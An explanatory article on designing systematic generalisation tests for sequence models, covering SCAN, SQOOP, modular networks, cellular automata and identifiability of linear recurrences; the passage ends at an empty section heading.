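# Systematic generalisation tests for sequence models: training on simple synthetic dynamics and testing on unseen ones

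## What these tests ask of a model

In a systematic generalisation test, researchers train a machine-learning model on some of the cases that a known rule covers, deliberately withhold the others, and then measure how well the model handles them. The idea goes back to a 1980s argument about whether neural networks could explain human thought. Researchers have since used such tests on models of language, images, and systems that change over time.

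In a simple example from *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video-generating models on short clips of balls moving at constant speed, then measured how fast the balls moved in the clips the models produced. For new balls within the training range of speeds and sizes, one model's average error was 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method introduces. For balls outside that range, the error was 0.427. A model that had learned that an unobstructed ball keeps its speed, whatever that speed is, should have done about equally well on both.

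At least one video model avoids this failure. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss* (2026) describes a model whose swinging objects obey a nonlinear law of motion in cases absent from training, although its training objective does not include the law. By the paper's criterion, a model has learned a law if its output obeys the law on unseen cases, whatever form the law takes inside the model.

### The parts of a test

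A sequence model predicts the next one or more elements of a series from the earlier ones. The elements may be words, video frames or rows of cells on a grid. A system produces the series, and its state is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. For a moving ball, the state is its position and velocity. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, from the current one.

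A model's input does not always contain the full state of the system. A single frame shows where a ball is but not how fast it moves, so Kang and colleagues gave their models three starting frames. Convincing output does not prove that a model tracks the state, either. *Motion Without State* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine video models with a physical simulator and found that the generated balls cleared 43 of 49 barriers higher than the point of release, which is impossible for a ball that only falls, rolls and bounces.

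The generator is the program that produces the sequences from a known rule. With it, the experimenter knows the correct answer for every case, including cases no model has seen, and controls which cases go into training. The training distribution consists of the starting states, parameter values and rules that the generator draws for training, and how often it draws each. The split divides the cases into those for training and those for the test, and choosing it takes most of the skill in designing a test.

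### Systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn gave the name systematicity to the connection between a speaker's ability to understand some sentences and their ability to understand certain others. For example, any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted this with learning a language by memorising an enormous phrase book. A learner can memorise any page without the rest, and so could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

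Their explanation was that sentences are made of parts that recur in different arrangements. They held that thoughts must be built in the same way, and concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network, the forerunner of today's neural networks. Even someone who doubts that conclusion can use the observation to design an experiment, in which a network is trained on some arrangements of the parts and tested on the others.

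Fodor and Pylyshyn also pointed out that vocabulary is not systematic. Knowing the word "cat" doesn't help a speaker understand "deciduous conifer", and people learn single words much as they would memorise a phrase book. So a model's failure on a part it has never seen doesn't show that it lacks systematicity. The test is fair only if what the model has already learned determines the correct answer in the new case.

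A model generalises systematically when it correctly handles new cases that follow from rules and parts it has already learned. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) gives the example of a model that trains on blue rectangles and green triangles and must then deal with blue triangles. Li's definition requires such recombination. Testing a model on a ball moving at a speed absent from training stretches the definition somewhat, since a new speed is not a new combination of old parts, but the same reasoning applies because the law that governs the familiar speeds also governs the new one.

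### Why an ordinary test cannot tell a rule from a table

Machine-learning researchers usually test a model on a random portion of the data held out from training, so the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. This is a good way to find out how the model will do on similar cases, but it can be useless for finding out whether the model follows the rule that generated them.

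Marcus (2003) illustrates the difficulty with a toy example in *Relations between Variables*. Four training rows each pair a string of four binary digits with an identical string, and a fifth string, 1111, is held out. Suppose the first string in each row is a system's current state and the second is its next state. The rule is then that the state never changes. One predictor follows this rule and copies its input. Another stores the four rows and, for any input, finds the stored row that differs in the fewest digits and returns that row's answer.

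| State now | Correct next state | Predictor that copies | Predictor that uses the nearest stored row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 | 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 | 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 (held out) | 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

If the test draws from the same four rows, both predictors score 100 per cent, no matter how many cases it includes. More generally, two predictors that agree on every case the training distribution can produce will score the same on any test from that distribution, however much they differ elsewhere. Only a case with zero probability in training can distinguish them, as the fifth row does here.

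A model that answers 1110 on the fifth row might have learned a different rule, "copy the first three digits and write 0 for the last". Marcus remarks that this rule is perfectly consistent with the four training rows, and that some networks infer it though few if any people would. A wrong answer on 1111 therefore shows that the model did not copy, but not whether it used a table or another rule. It also raises the question of whether it was reasonable to expect 1111 from the training rows.

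In practice, test cases seldom repeat training cases exactly, but near repeats have much the same effect. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) split the roughly 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 into training and test sets, and trained GPT-2, an early language model, on the training set. When the split was random, the model answered every test sum correctly. They then removed a block of 441 sums around 50 + 50 and trained the model afresh on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply inside the block, even though more than 95 per cent of the sums remained and every number still occurred in training. They call the model case-based because its success depended on having similar cases in training. A rule-based model's accuracy would hardly have depended on which sums were missing. They use "case-based" to describe the model's behaviour, and do not suppose that the network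 literally searches a store of examples.

The contrast between rule and table needs refining, because many rules contain tables. Column addition relies on remembered sums of single digits. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1, and its entire rule is a table. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so the table has eight entries, one for each possible pattern. Hu and colleagues distinguish rules from tables by whether the remembered items form a finite set that a reasonably sized training set can easily cover. The automaton easily meets this condition because its eight entries govern a row of any width for any number of steps, whereas a table of whole rows would need more than a million entries for a row of twenty cells.

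It also matters where a held-out case lies relative to the training cases. Interpolation is prediction for a case that the training cases surround, and extrapolation is prediction for a case outside their range. If a model trains on balls at speeds from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, a ball at speed 2.5 requires interpolation and one at speed 5 requires extrapolation. With several parameters, a case is surrounded if it is a weighted average of training cases, with no negative weights. The row 1111 therefore requires extrapolation, because every training row ends in 0 and an average of zeros can't be 1. The missing block of sums requires only interpolation, but the model still failed on it. Extrapolation is usually harder, but a model that relies on nearby training cases can also fail at interpolation if the gap is wide enough.

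### Rules in the weights and rules in the context

"Unseen dynamics" can mean two quite different things, depending on where the model has to get the rule from.

In the first arrangement, a single rule governs every sequence, and the model has to learn it in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that are fixed afterwards. Training withholds part of the rule, and the test checks whether the model can fill it in. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, used an automaton in which a cell's next value is 1 if its three-cell pattern contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Gray hid the output for one of the eight patterns by giving the model no feedback on any cell where that pattern occurred. Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, whose correct output is 1. The three closest patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0, so a predictor that relies on similarity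 gets 111 wrong. Gray proves that this holds for a broad class of such methods.

The model could still infer the hidden entry indirectly, because it had to predict four steps in a row, and a wrong value at a hidden cell causes errors in later predictions at cells where it did get feedback. Small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) recovered the hidden entry in 8 of 80 runs. On patterns where they had first failed, they succeeded in 47 of 60 runs after longer training. This shows that such a network can learn a part of a rule that it would get wrong by relying on similarity to the visible entries. However, these success rates are no reason to assume that any particular network has done so.

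In the second arrangement, the generator draws a new rule for each sequence, and the model must work out the rule from its context, the part of the sequence it has been given. The weights can therefore hold at most a method for finding the rule. Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on automata of this kind, many of them random, meaning that a pattern determines only the probabilities of what follows. They also derived the best possible prediction. If a pattern has occurred *n* times so far and a given value followed it *k* times, the probability of that value next is (*k* + α) / (*n* + *V*α), where *V* is the number of values a cell can take and α describes how random the generator's rules tend to be. For example, with two values and α = 1, if a pattern has occurred four times and a 1 followed it three times, the probability of a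 1 next is 4/6. The transformers came very close to this optimum on rules absent from training.

If the pattern has never occurred, the formula gives 1/2, a blind guess. Kazemian and colleagues therefore concentrate on predictions for which the pattern has already appeared in the context. Any test on wholly new rules needs similar caution, because a wrong prediction is not the model's fault if the context lacks the information needed to make the right one. The approach also applies beyond grids of cells. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), a transformer predicted held-out linear systems more accurately as it saw more of each sequence.

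Just as a model can handle a new case by matching it to similar cases from training, it can handle a new rule by matching it to similar rules. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, distinguish environment recognition, in which a model uses the context to identify an environment it knows from training, from environment learning, in which it works out the new dynamics from the context itself. They trained models on simulated carts that balance a pole, varying gravity, the two masses and the length of the pole. A model trained on four such carts did well on those four and much worse on new ones. A model trained on 8,000, drawn from a wide range, did far better on new carts, though it needed more than ten steps of context to overtake the first model. They explain the difference by the error each approach leaves. The error from recognition is as large as the mismatch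 between the new environment and the nearest familiar one, however long the context, while the bound on the error from learning shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the context's length.

The same kind of network may also generalise differently in the two arrangements. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) showed transformers items with two features, in the combinations AX, AW and BW, and then tested them on BX. Only the first feature determined the label. Networks that had learned the labels in their weights followed this rule and gave B's label. Networks that saw the same items only in context gave A's label and B's label equally often, as expected if they relied on overall similarity, because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW. Training on sequences that required the rule removed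 the difference. These were labelling tasks, not dynamics, but they are a good reason not to assume that a result from one arrangement holds in the other.

### Three kinds of test setting

A test on held-out dynamics gives the model parameter values that never occurred in training, such as a new speed or strength of gravity, or an entirely new rule that it must infer from context.

In a test on new combinations, every part occurs in training but some combinations do not. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tests models with questions about two objects that were paired only with other objects in training. Similarly, the SCAN commands require a network trained on "jump" and "walk twice" to carry out "jump twice".

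In a regime-shift test, the rule changes or the system moves into qualitatively different behaviour, for instance by crossing a tipping point. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) calls this problem "essentially unresolved" but presents techniques that predict some of these changes without retraining.

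## The 2018 experiment and the design it set

A year before Bahdanau and colleagues studied this problem with images, Lake and Baroni (2017) studied it with sequences in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the actions that carry it out. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by JUMP. A small grammar generates the commands and a fixed rule translates them into actions, so each command has one correct answer. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time, to do this translation.

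The best network, trained on a random 80 per cent of the commands, got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. Training on only 4 per cent of the commands, fewer than 850, still gave about 93 per cent accuracy. Every network had 100,000 training presentations, so those trained on fewer commands were shown each one more often.

They then withheld every command that combined "jump" with anything else. The networks were trained on "jump" alone, repeated many times, and on every command for walking, running and looking. The network that did best across all the experiments got 0.08 per cent of the withheld commands right, and no design they tried got more than 1.2 per cent. The same test with "turn left" gave about 90 per cent, probably because a left turn is also part of the answer to "walk left" and many other training commands, whereas the action JUMP occurred in training only as the answer to "jump".

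Lake and Baroni acknowledged that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some combined "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining combined "jump" commands was 38.3 per cent with 8 added, 77.8 per cent with 16, and 88.4 per cent with 32. A learner that had the rule for "twice" and knew that "jump" was a verb would presumably not have needed 32 examples.

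In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) withheld new combinations of words that were all common in training, so that no verb was unfamiliar. A network trained on many commands with "around left" and "right", but none with "around right", scored 2.46 per cent on commands containing "around right". When they withheld only "jump around right" and kept "around right" with the other three verbs, accuracy was 98.43 per cent. They also varied the number of verbs seen with "around right" in training from none to three, and one verb was nearly enough for perfect scores on "jump around right". So the network could extend a familiar pattern to another verb, but could not assemble the pattern from "around" and "right".

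Standard networks still do poorly on parts of SCAN. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that two-layer transformers trained from scratch got none of the withheld "jump" commands right. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The models got 69 to 79 per cent on "turn left" and 12 to 23 per cent on commands that need longer action sequences than any in training. Specialised methods do much better. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a system that reaches 99.59 per cent on the full task after training on random grammars instead of SCAN commands.

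### The SQOOP dataset

Bahdanau and colleagues tested which kinds of network can answer questions about every pair of objects after training on only a few pairs. Their dataset, SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs), consists of small images, each showing five letters or digits at random positions, and yes-no questions such as "Is there an A left of a B?". The objects are the 26 letters and 10 digits, and the relations are left of, right of, above and below. A question never names the same object twice, so there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

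The split depends on one number, *k*. For each left-hand object, the generator picks *k* right-hand objects at random and puts the questions about those pairs, with all four relations, into the training set. The remaining questions form the test set. Training covers 36 × 4 × *k* questions and the test covers 36 × 4 × (35 − *k*). With *k* = 1, A might appear on the left only with B in training, and the network must then answer test questions that have A on the left and any of the other 34 objects on the right.

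| *k* | Training questions | Test questions | Training images per question (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 4,896 | 6,944 |
| 2 | 288 | 4,752 | 3,472 |
| 4 | 576 | 4,464 | 1,736 |
| 8 | 1,152 | 3,888 | 868 |
| 18 | 2,592 | 2,448 | 386 |
| 35 | 5,040 | 5,040, with new images | 198 |

The number of training examples stays at about a million for every value of *k* (last column). If it had shrunk with the number of questions, a poor result at *k* = 1 might have meant only that the network had overfitted to a small set of images.

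The bottom row is a control. With *k* = 35, every question appeared in training and only the images are new, so a network that fails there cannot do the task at all. Its failures at lower values of *k* therefore don't show whether it can handle new combinations.

The generator also blocks some easy ways of guessing. Half the answers are yes and half are no, so random guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. Both objects in the question always appear in the image, so a network cannot answer "no" just because one is missing. The "no" images also contain distractors. If the question is whether an A is left of a B, some other object lies to the right of the A and some other object to the left of the B. A network that checks only whether the A has something on its right will wrongly answer "yes".

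### Generic and modular networks

All the networks begin with layers that turn the image into a grid of features. They differ in how they combine those features with the question.

Bahdanau and colleagues tested four generic networks, meaning networks with no parts designed for this task. The two that matter most for the results are FiLM and MAC. FiLM encodes the whole question as a list of numbers and uses them to scale and shift the image features. MAC applies a chain of 12 units, each of which can give more weight to particular words and image regions.

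A neural module network is built for each question from small networks called modules. In SQOOP, each network has three modules, one for each of the two object words and one for the relation word. The designer must choose the layout, meaning how the modules connect, and which word controls which module.

In the tree layout, the first object's module and the second object's module each receive the image features, and the relation module receives their outputs. This layout suits the task because the first two modules can each locate one object and the third can compare the positions, regardless of which objects they belong to. In the chain layout, the image features go into the first object's module, whose output goes into the second object's module, whose output goes into the relation module. The second module must therefore locate its own object while preserving what the first one found.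 A variant of the chain also connects the image features directly to every module.

Bahdanau and colleagues tried each layout with two kinds of module. In a Residual module, the word determines all the weights. Find modules all use the same weights, and the word only adjusts the strength of the signals inside the module.

### Results with one partner per object

At *k* = 1 the tree networks answered almost every test question correctly, with either kind of module. MAC got 13.67 per cent wrong on average and FiLM 34.73 per cent. The chain networks did barely better than guessing, but adding the direct connections to the image brought them up to about the level of the generic networks.

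The control shows which networks could learn the task at all. FiLM and MAC made errors on fewer than 1 per cent of the *k* = 35 questions, and the chain network also had little difficulty with them. The other two generic networks, a plain convolutional one and a Relation Network, did not master the task at any setting. Without the control, their low scores at *k* = 1 would have looked like the same kind of failure as FiLM's.

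MAC and FiLM differed in a way the averages don't show. Three of 15 MAC runs had an error rate of about 0.5 per cent, while every FiLM run had one of about 30 per cent. In the successful MAC runs, one unit concentrated strongly on the first object word and another on the second. So MAC can represent a solution that works for new pairs, but training usually doesn't produce it. Doubling the width of MAC's units cut the average error to 4.62 per cent, with a spread between runs as large as the average. Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that none of their changes significantly closed the gap to the tree.

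Five chain networks trained at *k* = 1 agreed with one another on the test questions barely more often than chance. Their answers outside the training questions were close to arbitrary, and they had evidently not learned a common wrong rule.

The test is still hard for newer generic networks. In *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) trained a transformer, FiLM, several other networks and their own modular design on SQOOP. All were nearly perfect on new images of familiar pairs. On new pairs at *k* = 1, their own network scored highest, at 72.9 per cent, about 5 points ahead of the next. That is well below MAC's 2018 average of 86 per cent, although the training set-ups differ. They left out tree networks, which need a layout supplied by hand.

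### Learning the structure instead of supplying it

That objection to the tree is serious, because whoever chooses the tree and assigns each word to the right module has already supplied much of the solution. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore tested whether a network could learn either the tree or the word assignments from the training questions.

For the layout, they built a network that contains both a tree and a chain and learns a probability *p* for the tree. Its probability of answering "yes" is an average of the two:

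P(yes) = *p* × P(yes from the tree) + (1 − *p*) × P(yes from the chain)

Training adjusts *p* along with everything else. The outcome at *k* = 1 depended heavily on where *p* started.

| Module | Starting probability of the tree | Probability after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.89% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.64% |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.16% |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.54% |
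| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.78% |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.41% |

Neither kind of network moved towards the tree when it started at 0.1. Bahdanau and colleagues argue that 0.1 is a generous start, since a harder task would have vastly more than two possible layouts. With more varied training, at *k* = 18, three of the five Residual networks that started at 0.1 reached the tree, but the Find networks still did not.

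The networks in the second row of the table made few errors without ever settling on a layout, so a low error rate did not mean that training had selected the right structure. When Bahdanau and colleagues tested the two halves separately, the tree half was right about 99 per cent of the time and the chain half about 60 per cent. The chain's answers were mostly noise, so the tree's output usually determined the average, though with less confidence than a pure tree would have had.

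For the assignment of words, they fixed the tree and let each module learn how much weight to give each word. The average error was 27.19 per cent at *k* = 1. At *k* = 2 it was 2.82 per cent, with nine of ten runs almost perfect and one failing badly. At *k* = 18 all ten runs succeeded.

Bahdanau and colleagues also measured how cleanly the two object modules split the object words between them. For each module, they calculated the attention weight on each object word as a share of the module's total weight on both object words. They then took the larger of the two modules' shares for each word, and used the smaller of these two values as the score. Suppose module 1 gives 0.6 to the first object, 0.1 to the second and 0.3 to the relation, and module 2 gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The largest share is 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, for the first object and 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, for the second, so the score is 0.75.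 If both modules put no weight on one of the objects, the score would be 0. At *k* = 1, the networks with high scores were the ones that answered new questions well, while at *k* = 2 many succeeded with a score of only about 0.6. A clean split is not sufficient in every design. When they forced half of MAC's units to attend to one object word and half to the other, it performed worse than in its own successful runs.

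### How much modularity is needed

The 2018 results left open how finely to divide the work among modules. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, gave every module network the correct layout and varied the division. Some networks used a single module for all the sub-tasks, such as recognising red or recognising a 7. Others used a separate module for each sub-task, or one for each group of related sub-tasks, such as colours or digits. The researchers varied the division separately for the layers that process the image, the modules in the middle and the final classifier.

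Most of the tests used handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and brightness, and withheld some of the 450 possible combinations from training. All the networks were close to 100 per cent accurate on familiar combinations. On new ones, the intermediate division did best, and it helped most in the layers that process the image, which designers usually leave undivided. Some of the gaps between networks were about 15 percentage points. Using ten times as much training data, with no new combinations, did not raise accuracy in the two tasks where this was tried.

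D'Amario and colleagues also reran SQOOP, and found that the tree's near-perfect score depended on the extra objects in each image. In the original dataset, only the questions leave out pairs. The other objects in each image are random, so a network trained at *k* = 1 still sees A beside every other letter and digit, although no question asks about most of those pairs. They made a version in which each training image contains just the two objects in the question. The two tree networks, which had scored above 99 per cent with five objects, fell to 84 and 88.5 per cent. MAC fell from 84 to 66 per cent, while FiLM rose from 70 to 77. The right layout therefore did not guarantee success with the restricted images, though removing the extra objects also removes distractors, so the missing pairs may not explain the whole drop.

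A modular design also does not ensure that each module learns a useful function. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) reports that specialised modules improve performance substantially when a task involves many rules but not when it involves few, and that standard modular networks often specialise poorly. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024), Jarvis, Klein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a mathematical analysis of simple linear modules.

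### What carries over to dynamics

SQOOP has no dynamics, but much of its design does not depend on images. Suppose a generator combines 12 force laws with 12 kinds of friction, giving 144 systems. A designer can make a combinatorial split like SQOOP's by training on each force law with *k* kinds of friction and testing on the remaining combinations.

Testing at several values of *k* is much more informative than testing at one. In SQOOP at *k* = 1, the hardest setting, MAC made half as many errors as the tree that had to learn its word assignment. At *k* = 2, however, that tree succeeded in nine of ten runs and MAC in only one.

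The rule that every part must occur in training is also worth copying, but SQOOP applies it loosely. Each object always occurs on the left of some training question, but whether it occurs on the right depends on the random draws. At *k* = 1, the chance that it never does is (34/35)³⁵, or about 36 per cent, so around 13 of the 36 objects will usually be missing from the right-hand side. The tree network can handle this because a word sets up a module in the same way on either side. A network that encodes the whole question has to learn that B means the same thing in both places, so some of FiLM's and MAC's errors may come from unfamiliar positions rather than unfamiliar pairs.

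In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) avoided the gap by choosing training pairs so that every value of both attributes occurred in exactly *k* of them. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on series of simple text operations, such as sorting and filtering. Accuracy on new series fell steadily as the positions and neighbours of the operations diverged from those in training.

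Pruthi and colleagues found a second problem, which is that a new combination may not be a new task. Two different series of operations can have the same effect, and transformers trained only on final answers scored near zero when the test excluded any series equivalent to one in training. SQOOP contains such duplicates, since "A left of B" and "B right of A" always have the same answer. At *k* = 1 about one test question in 35 has its reversed version in training, but at *k* = 18 about half do. The same problem can arise in dynamics, where doubling both the mass on a frictionless spring and the spring's stiffness gives a new combination of parameters but the same motion.

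Keeping the amount of data constant is easy for sequences. Lake and Baroni had already done so, and *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) describes transformers trained on 4 to 80 per cent of the SCAN training commands with the total number of examples fixed. The *k* = 35 control also has a simple counterpart, which is to train on all 144 systems and test on new starting states. If a model fails this test, the experimenter should fix the model or the training before drawing conclusions from the withheld combinations.

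The tree's success is harder to transfer to dynamics. It shows that a network with the right structure can learn the parts from very few combinations, but people supplied that structure. The equivalent would be a network with separate components for force and friction, connected as they are in the equation of motion. If that network passed, it would be evidence that the withheld cases are answerable, but hardly any evidence that an ordinary sequence model could learn the same structure without being given it.

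SQOOP has no time dimension, either. The network sees the whole scene at once and gives one answer, which is right or wrong. A sequence model may have to infer a velocity from several observations before it can apply any rule. In a rollout, where it takes its own predictions as inputs, a small error at the first step affects every later prediction. A model could therefore combine force and friction correctly and still end up far from the true path after a hundred steps, a failure that a yes-no question about a single image cannot produce.

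## Choosing dynamics whose rule is known and recoverable

A designer starts by choosing a system for which the generator can supply the exact rule, the full state at every step and the value of every parameter. Recordings of real equipment rarely supply all three. Won (2026), in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, tested whether forecasting models can predict how a system's output would change if its input changed. Won could rerun the simulated systems with the new input and compare the results, but the recorded systems had no second run, so Won could check only the forecasts of what had actually happened.

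The data that the model receives must also determine the correct answer, a property that researchers call identifiability.

### Types of generator

| Generator | Its rule | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automaton | A table gives each cell's next value from nearby cells | The designer can count every possible rule | The context may not show every table entry |
| Linear recurrence | The next number is a weighted sum of earlier ones | Simple algebra recovers the rule | It produces only growth, decay and oscillation |
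| Finite automaton | A table gives the next state from the current state and an input | The designer can track a hidden state exactly | Different tables can produce the same output |
| Simulated mechanics | Laws of motion govern masses, springs and friction | Parameters have a physical meaning | Different parameters can produce the same motion |
| Other differential equations | Equations give each variable's rate of change | They cover a huge range of behaviour | Small errors can grow quickly |

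The number of possible rules for a cellular automaton depends on the size of its rule table. A table with eight binary entries allows only 2⁸ = 256 rules, few enough for a network to memorise. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, used a grid in which a cell's next value depends on its own value and on how many of its eight neighbours are 1. Its table has 18 entries, which allows 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules. They trained on half of these rules and kept the other half for testing.

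A turnstile is a simple finite automaton. It is either locked or unlocked, and a coin or a push can change its state. A model that is given only the sequence of coins and pushes has to track whether the turnstile is locked, and the designer can always tell whether the model's answer is right.

Differential equations offer the most variety. *Panda* (Lai, Bao and Gilpin, 2025) generated about 20,000 chaotic systems from 129 published ones by randomly altering parameters and coupling pairs of systems so that one drove the other. It discarded any system that settled down, grew without bound or repeated. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially during a rollout.

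Computers also solve most differential equations only approximately, so the sequences follow an approximation of the rule. Won's simulator took 8 calculation steps per sample for most systems but 40 for one with friction, which changes sharply when the motion reverses. Designers can check their simulators by halving the step size and seeing whether the sequences change.

### A worked example

Linear recurrences are the easiest place to see what a model can and cannot work out. In this family, two numbers determine the rule:

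*x*(*t*+1) = *a*·*x*(*t*) + *b*·*x*(*t*−1), with *a* = 2*r*·cos(*ω*) and *b* = −*r*²

Each sequence is an oscillation that advances by an angle *ω* at each step and keeps a fraction *r* of its amplitude, where *r* is between 0 and 1. The position of a weight bouncing on a spring with friction, measured at regular intervals, follows this rule. The state consists of the two latest values.

Suppose a model sees 2, 2, 1, 0. The third and fourth values give two equations:

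1 = 2*a* + 2*b*

0 = *a* + 2*b*

Subtracting the second from the first gives *a* = 1, and then *b* = −0.5. The next value must be 1 × 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. In terms of the other parameters, *r* is about 0.71 and *ω* is 45°, so one full oscillation takes eight steps.

After only 2, 2, 1, the model has one equation for two unknowns. The fourth value is 0.5 − *r*², which can lie anywhere from −0.5 to about 0.41, so it would be unfair to mark a model wrong for predicting 0.2. Once the fourth value has appeared, a few lines of code can predict the rest of the sequence perfectly, so any later error comes from the model and not from missing information.

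The general solution has an exception:

*a* = (*x*(2)·*x*(3) − *x*(1)·*x*(4)) / (*x*(2)² − *x*(1)·*x*(3))

*b* = (*x*(2)·*x*(4) − *x*(3)²) / (*x*(2)² − *x*(1)·*x*(3))

If *x*(2)² = *x*(1)·*x*(3), the denominator is zero and the four values don't determine *a* and *b*. For example, the sequence 4, 2, 1, 0.5 fits both *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0 and *a* = 1, *b* = −0.25. Both rules give 0.25 next, so it is still fair to test the next value. But if the same system restarted from 0, 1, the first rule would give 0.5 and the second would give 1. A question about the restarted system would have no correct answer unless the model could rule out one of the two rules in some other way.

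Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025), in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, study the same problem in systems with many variables. A system that starts in an "unlucky" state stays within one part of its range, so its trajectory doesn't show how it would behave elsewhere. A random start almost never causes this if every variable influences every other, but if many influences are missing, some systems are unidentifiable from any start. Two variables that never change are enough, because a constant effect on a third could come from either of them. By Casolo and colleagues' formula, a system with five variables, where each possible influence is absent with probability 0.8, has at least a 53 per cent chance of being unidentifiable from any start. A generator that draws sparse random systems therefore needs to check for unidentifiable ones.

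### Whether the context contains the answer

Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, estimated how many 20-cell rows a context needs to show every entry of a 32-entry table. If patterns occurred at random, seeing all 32 would take about 32 × (ln 32 + 0.58) ≈ 129 cells on average, or roughly 6.5 rows. Burtsev's transformer stopped improving on unseen rules after about 8 rows.

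An average doesn't guarantee that any particular sequence is long enough. Guo and Liu gave their models eight frames of context and found that about a third of unfiltered sequences depended on table entries that didn't appear in those frames. They excluded these sequences from their main tests. Kazemian and colleagues were stricter, keeping only test sequences whose context contained every possible pattern. This condition is simple to check, but it favours sequences with varied behaviour over those that quickly go blank. When the evidence is indirect, as with the hidden table entry in Gray's experiment, a constraint solver can check that only one answer fits.

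Knowledge of the family can make up for a gap in the context. If the generator in the worked example only used values of *r* above 0.9, the values 2, 2, 1 would already confine the fourth value to between −0.5 and −0.31. In one of their tests, Guo and Liu withheld some table entries from the context, but a model could infer them from a regularity that the rules shared.

A single sine-wave input reveals how a system responds at only one frequency. Won compared forecasting models with ARX, a classical method that fits a linear recurrence with added input terms. Errors were scaled so that 0 is a perfect prediction of the change in output and 1 is no better than predicting no change. On one class of simulated systems with a sine-wave input, ARX had an error of 0.78. The forecasting model Chronos-2 had an error of 0.96 as released, but 0.23 after further training on simulated systems, even though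 that training included no sine-wave inputs. The accuracy of a solver that uses only the context is therefore not always an upper limit for a model.

### Noise and hidden variables

With noise, four values no longer fix the rule exactly. If noise changes the last value of 2, 2, 1, 0 to 0.1, the equations give *a* = 0.9 and *b* = −0.4, and the predicted next value is −0.31 instead of −0.5. Slow oscillations are much more sensitive to noise because the denominator in the formulas for *a* and *b* is proportional to sin²(*ω*). For the same size and decay, it is about 46 times smaller at 6° per step than at 45°. Longer contexts help because a solver can fit many values at once.

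The best reference solver depends on the noise. Tang, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks*, compared two networks with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements. The filter had each system's exact parameters, while the networks had to infer the system from its outputs, so a performance gap near the start of a sequence partly reflects what the networks hadn't yet had a chance to learn. The filter is optimal for linear systems whose noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step. When the noise was correlated over 15 steps, both networks outperformed the filter after a short initial period.

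Noise can also hide a large difference between a model and a solver. On simulated oscillators without noise, Won found an error of 0.73 for Chronos-2 and 0.00 for ARX. When the noise reached 30 per cent of the output's standard deviation, the errors were 0.37 and 0.36. Tested only at that noise level, the two would have seemed equally good at identifying the system. Won could not fully establish why Chronos-2 improved with noise.

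Hidden variables are harmless if the model can reconstruct them, as it can work out a ball's velocity from several frames. Tang and colleagues used systems with five state variables and only three outputs, but they kept only observable systems, in which someone who knows the parameters can work out the full state from the outputs over time. Without such a condition, a hidden variable could affect later outputs without having affected any in the context. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025) reports that a model built for unseen systems can fail when the observed series and its history do not properly capture the state.

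### Sampling interval and number format

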